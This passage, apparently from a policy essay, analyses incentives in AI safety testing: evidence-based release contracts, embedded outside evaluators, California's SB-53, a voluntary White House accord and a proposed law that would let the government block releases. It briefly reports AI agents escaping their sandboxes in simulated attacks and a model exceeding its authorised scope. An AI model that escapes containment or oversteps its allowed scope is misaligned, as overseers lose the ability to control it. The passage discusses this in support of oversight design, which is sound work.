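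Tests that AI developers run themselves fit this rule badly because they cost little compared with the value of a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing costs $2 million, a release is worth $1 billion, and a dangerous model passes 20% of the time. A developer with a dangerous model expects to gain $198 million by testing it, before counting any harm the model does. A fine for failing would have to exceed about $250 million to remove this incentive, and such a fine would also discourage honest developers from testing.

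Bates and colleagues propose tying the reward to the strength of the evidence, so that a company with a bad product can't expect to earn more than the trial costs. They prove that such a contract gives the regulator the best worst-case result. Risk-averse companies with bad products also stay away, but some with good products may too.

The original contract doesn't let applicants keep testing and stop when the results suit them. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to allow this, using the always-valid tests described earlier. If the product is bad, the chance that the evidence in its favour ever reaches level *a* is at most 1/*a*. A reward *r* for reaching that level therefore pays an applicant with a bad product at most *r*/*a* on average, and the regulator has to keep the sum of these amounts below the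 cost of entry.

This scheme would suit the staged release of an AI model. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could allow a limited release worth $100 million when the evidence for safety reaches 20, and a wider one worth another $500 million when it reaches 100. A developer with a dangerous model would expect to earn at most 100/20 + 500/100 = $10 million, which only covers the entry cost. Running more tests would not raise that maximum, provided the developer counted every result.

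These contracts rely on honest data. Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant can't secretly influence the trial's outcome, but a developer that runs its own test can do so in all the ways described above. They also assume that applicants know how good their products are, and a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. The theory shows how strict a test should be and how to handle repeated attempts, but someone still has to check that the results are genuine.

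### Access, pay and the power to stop

Evaluators need enough access to find a problem, pay that doesn't depend on what they find, and someone who can act on their findings. Current arrangements and proposals differ most in how much access they provide and how much power to act on the findings.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | What can follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | The developer's published safety framework | A fine of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework |
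| White House accord | What a company shows its external auditor | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised | Daily work, including training | A report |
| Anthropic's proposed law | Published test results, risk reports and an independent review | The government can block or deter a release |

Outside testers who examine a finished model see only what the developer lets them see. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's systems and agents after the Hugging Face attack and published their findings. Such a review can reveal faults that the company missed, but it usually happens after the damage is done.

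Embedded evaluators would work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Evaluators who watch a test from the start could notice discarded variants or a scoring rule that changed halfway through. The arrangement has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

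Working so closely together could bias evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But that supports embedding evaluators only if the company can't choose, pay and dismiss them as it likes. thezvi also pointed out that AI companies have not yet given evaluators all the access the companies promised.

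Under Anthropic's proposed law, each large developer would engage at least one qualified evaluator, while governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding. If developers can choose their own evaluators, the law could recreate the old audit market in Gujarat, where lenient auditors won business. A public agency could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers.

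California's SB-53 relies mainly on publication. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and allows fines for violating it. It is unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Even the maximum fine of $1 million would matter little to a company like Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion works out to $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

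Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, agreeing to police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and carries no fines, and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI has proposed an outside evaluator without the power to block deployment. Anthropic goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for the government to have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. If a penalty were, for illustration, 1% of annual revenue, Anthropic would owe about $680 million at its third-quarter revenue rate, which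 is enough to affect a release decision.

The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This spares small developers the cost, but a small company with a dangerous model could fall outside the rules. The proposed power also concerns deployment, so blocking a release would not stop the training run or the developer's internal use of the model.

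A body with the power to block releases can make mistakes too. It would have to rely on the same noisy tests as developers, and its staff might fear being blamed for a missed halt more than they fear the harm from a false one. Anthropic wants safeguards against misuse of the power and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter approach. Bates and colleagues' rule still matters, because a government that can block a release but relies on the developer's own results lacks reliable grounds for doing so.

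### The case for self-run tests, and its limits

Developers have good reasons to keep running their own tests. They have the model's weights, training data and records of its internal activity, and they can fine-tune it freely. They can also test at every stage of training without waiting for outsiders. If outsiders had less access or computing power, replacing the developer's tests with theirs could increase missed halts. An outside team could do more good by choosing some of the tests, setting the scoring rules and repeating a random sample of the tests.

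In 2026, some developers also published results against their own interest. OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped their sandboxes in its own simulated attacks, and that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope. Amodei wrote that incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, had happened at Anthropic. Self-run tests can therefore produce unwelcome results, and companies sometimes act on them.

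A developer's disclosure of a failure is better evidence of candour if the failure could have stayed secret. OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack on another company, so its account of the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence of its candour. Its publication of internal test results is better evidence, because outsiders might never have learned of them. But outsiders don't know how many bad results developers have withheld, and a company can gain trust by admitting to some failures. The published cases therefore can't show how often self-run tests lead to a necessary halt.

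Outsiders also can't verify a pause that a developer declares for itself. They can see that a company hasn't released a model, but not whether it has stopped training one. Even after OpenAI described its September halt in detail, news reports gave dates 18 days apart for the incident that led to it. A developer could announce a pause and continue the same work as a smaller run, or classify capability research as safety research.

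An industry-wide halt is weaker when companies can't check whether their rivals have stopped, because each has less reason to stop itself. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step towards verifiable commitments to slow down. To confirm a pause, the evaluators would need to see every large computing job a company runs, including jobs in rented data centres, not just the project it says it has stopped.
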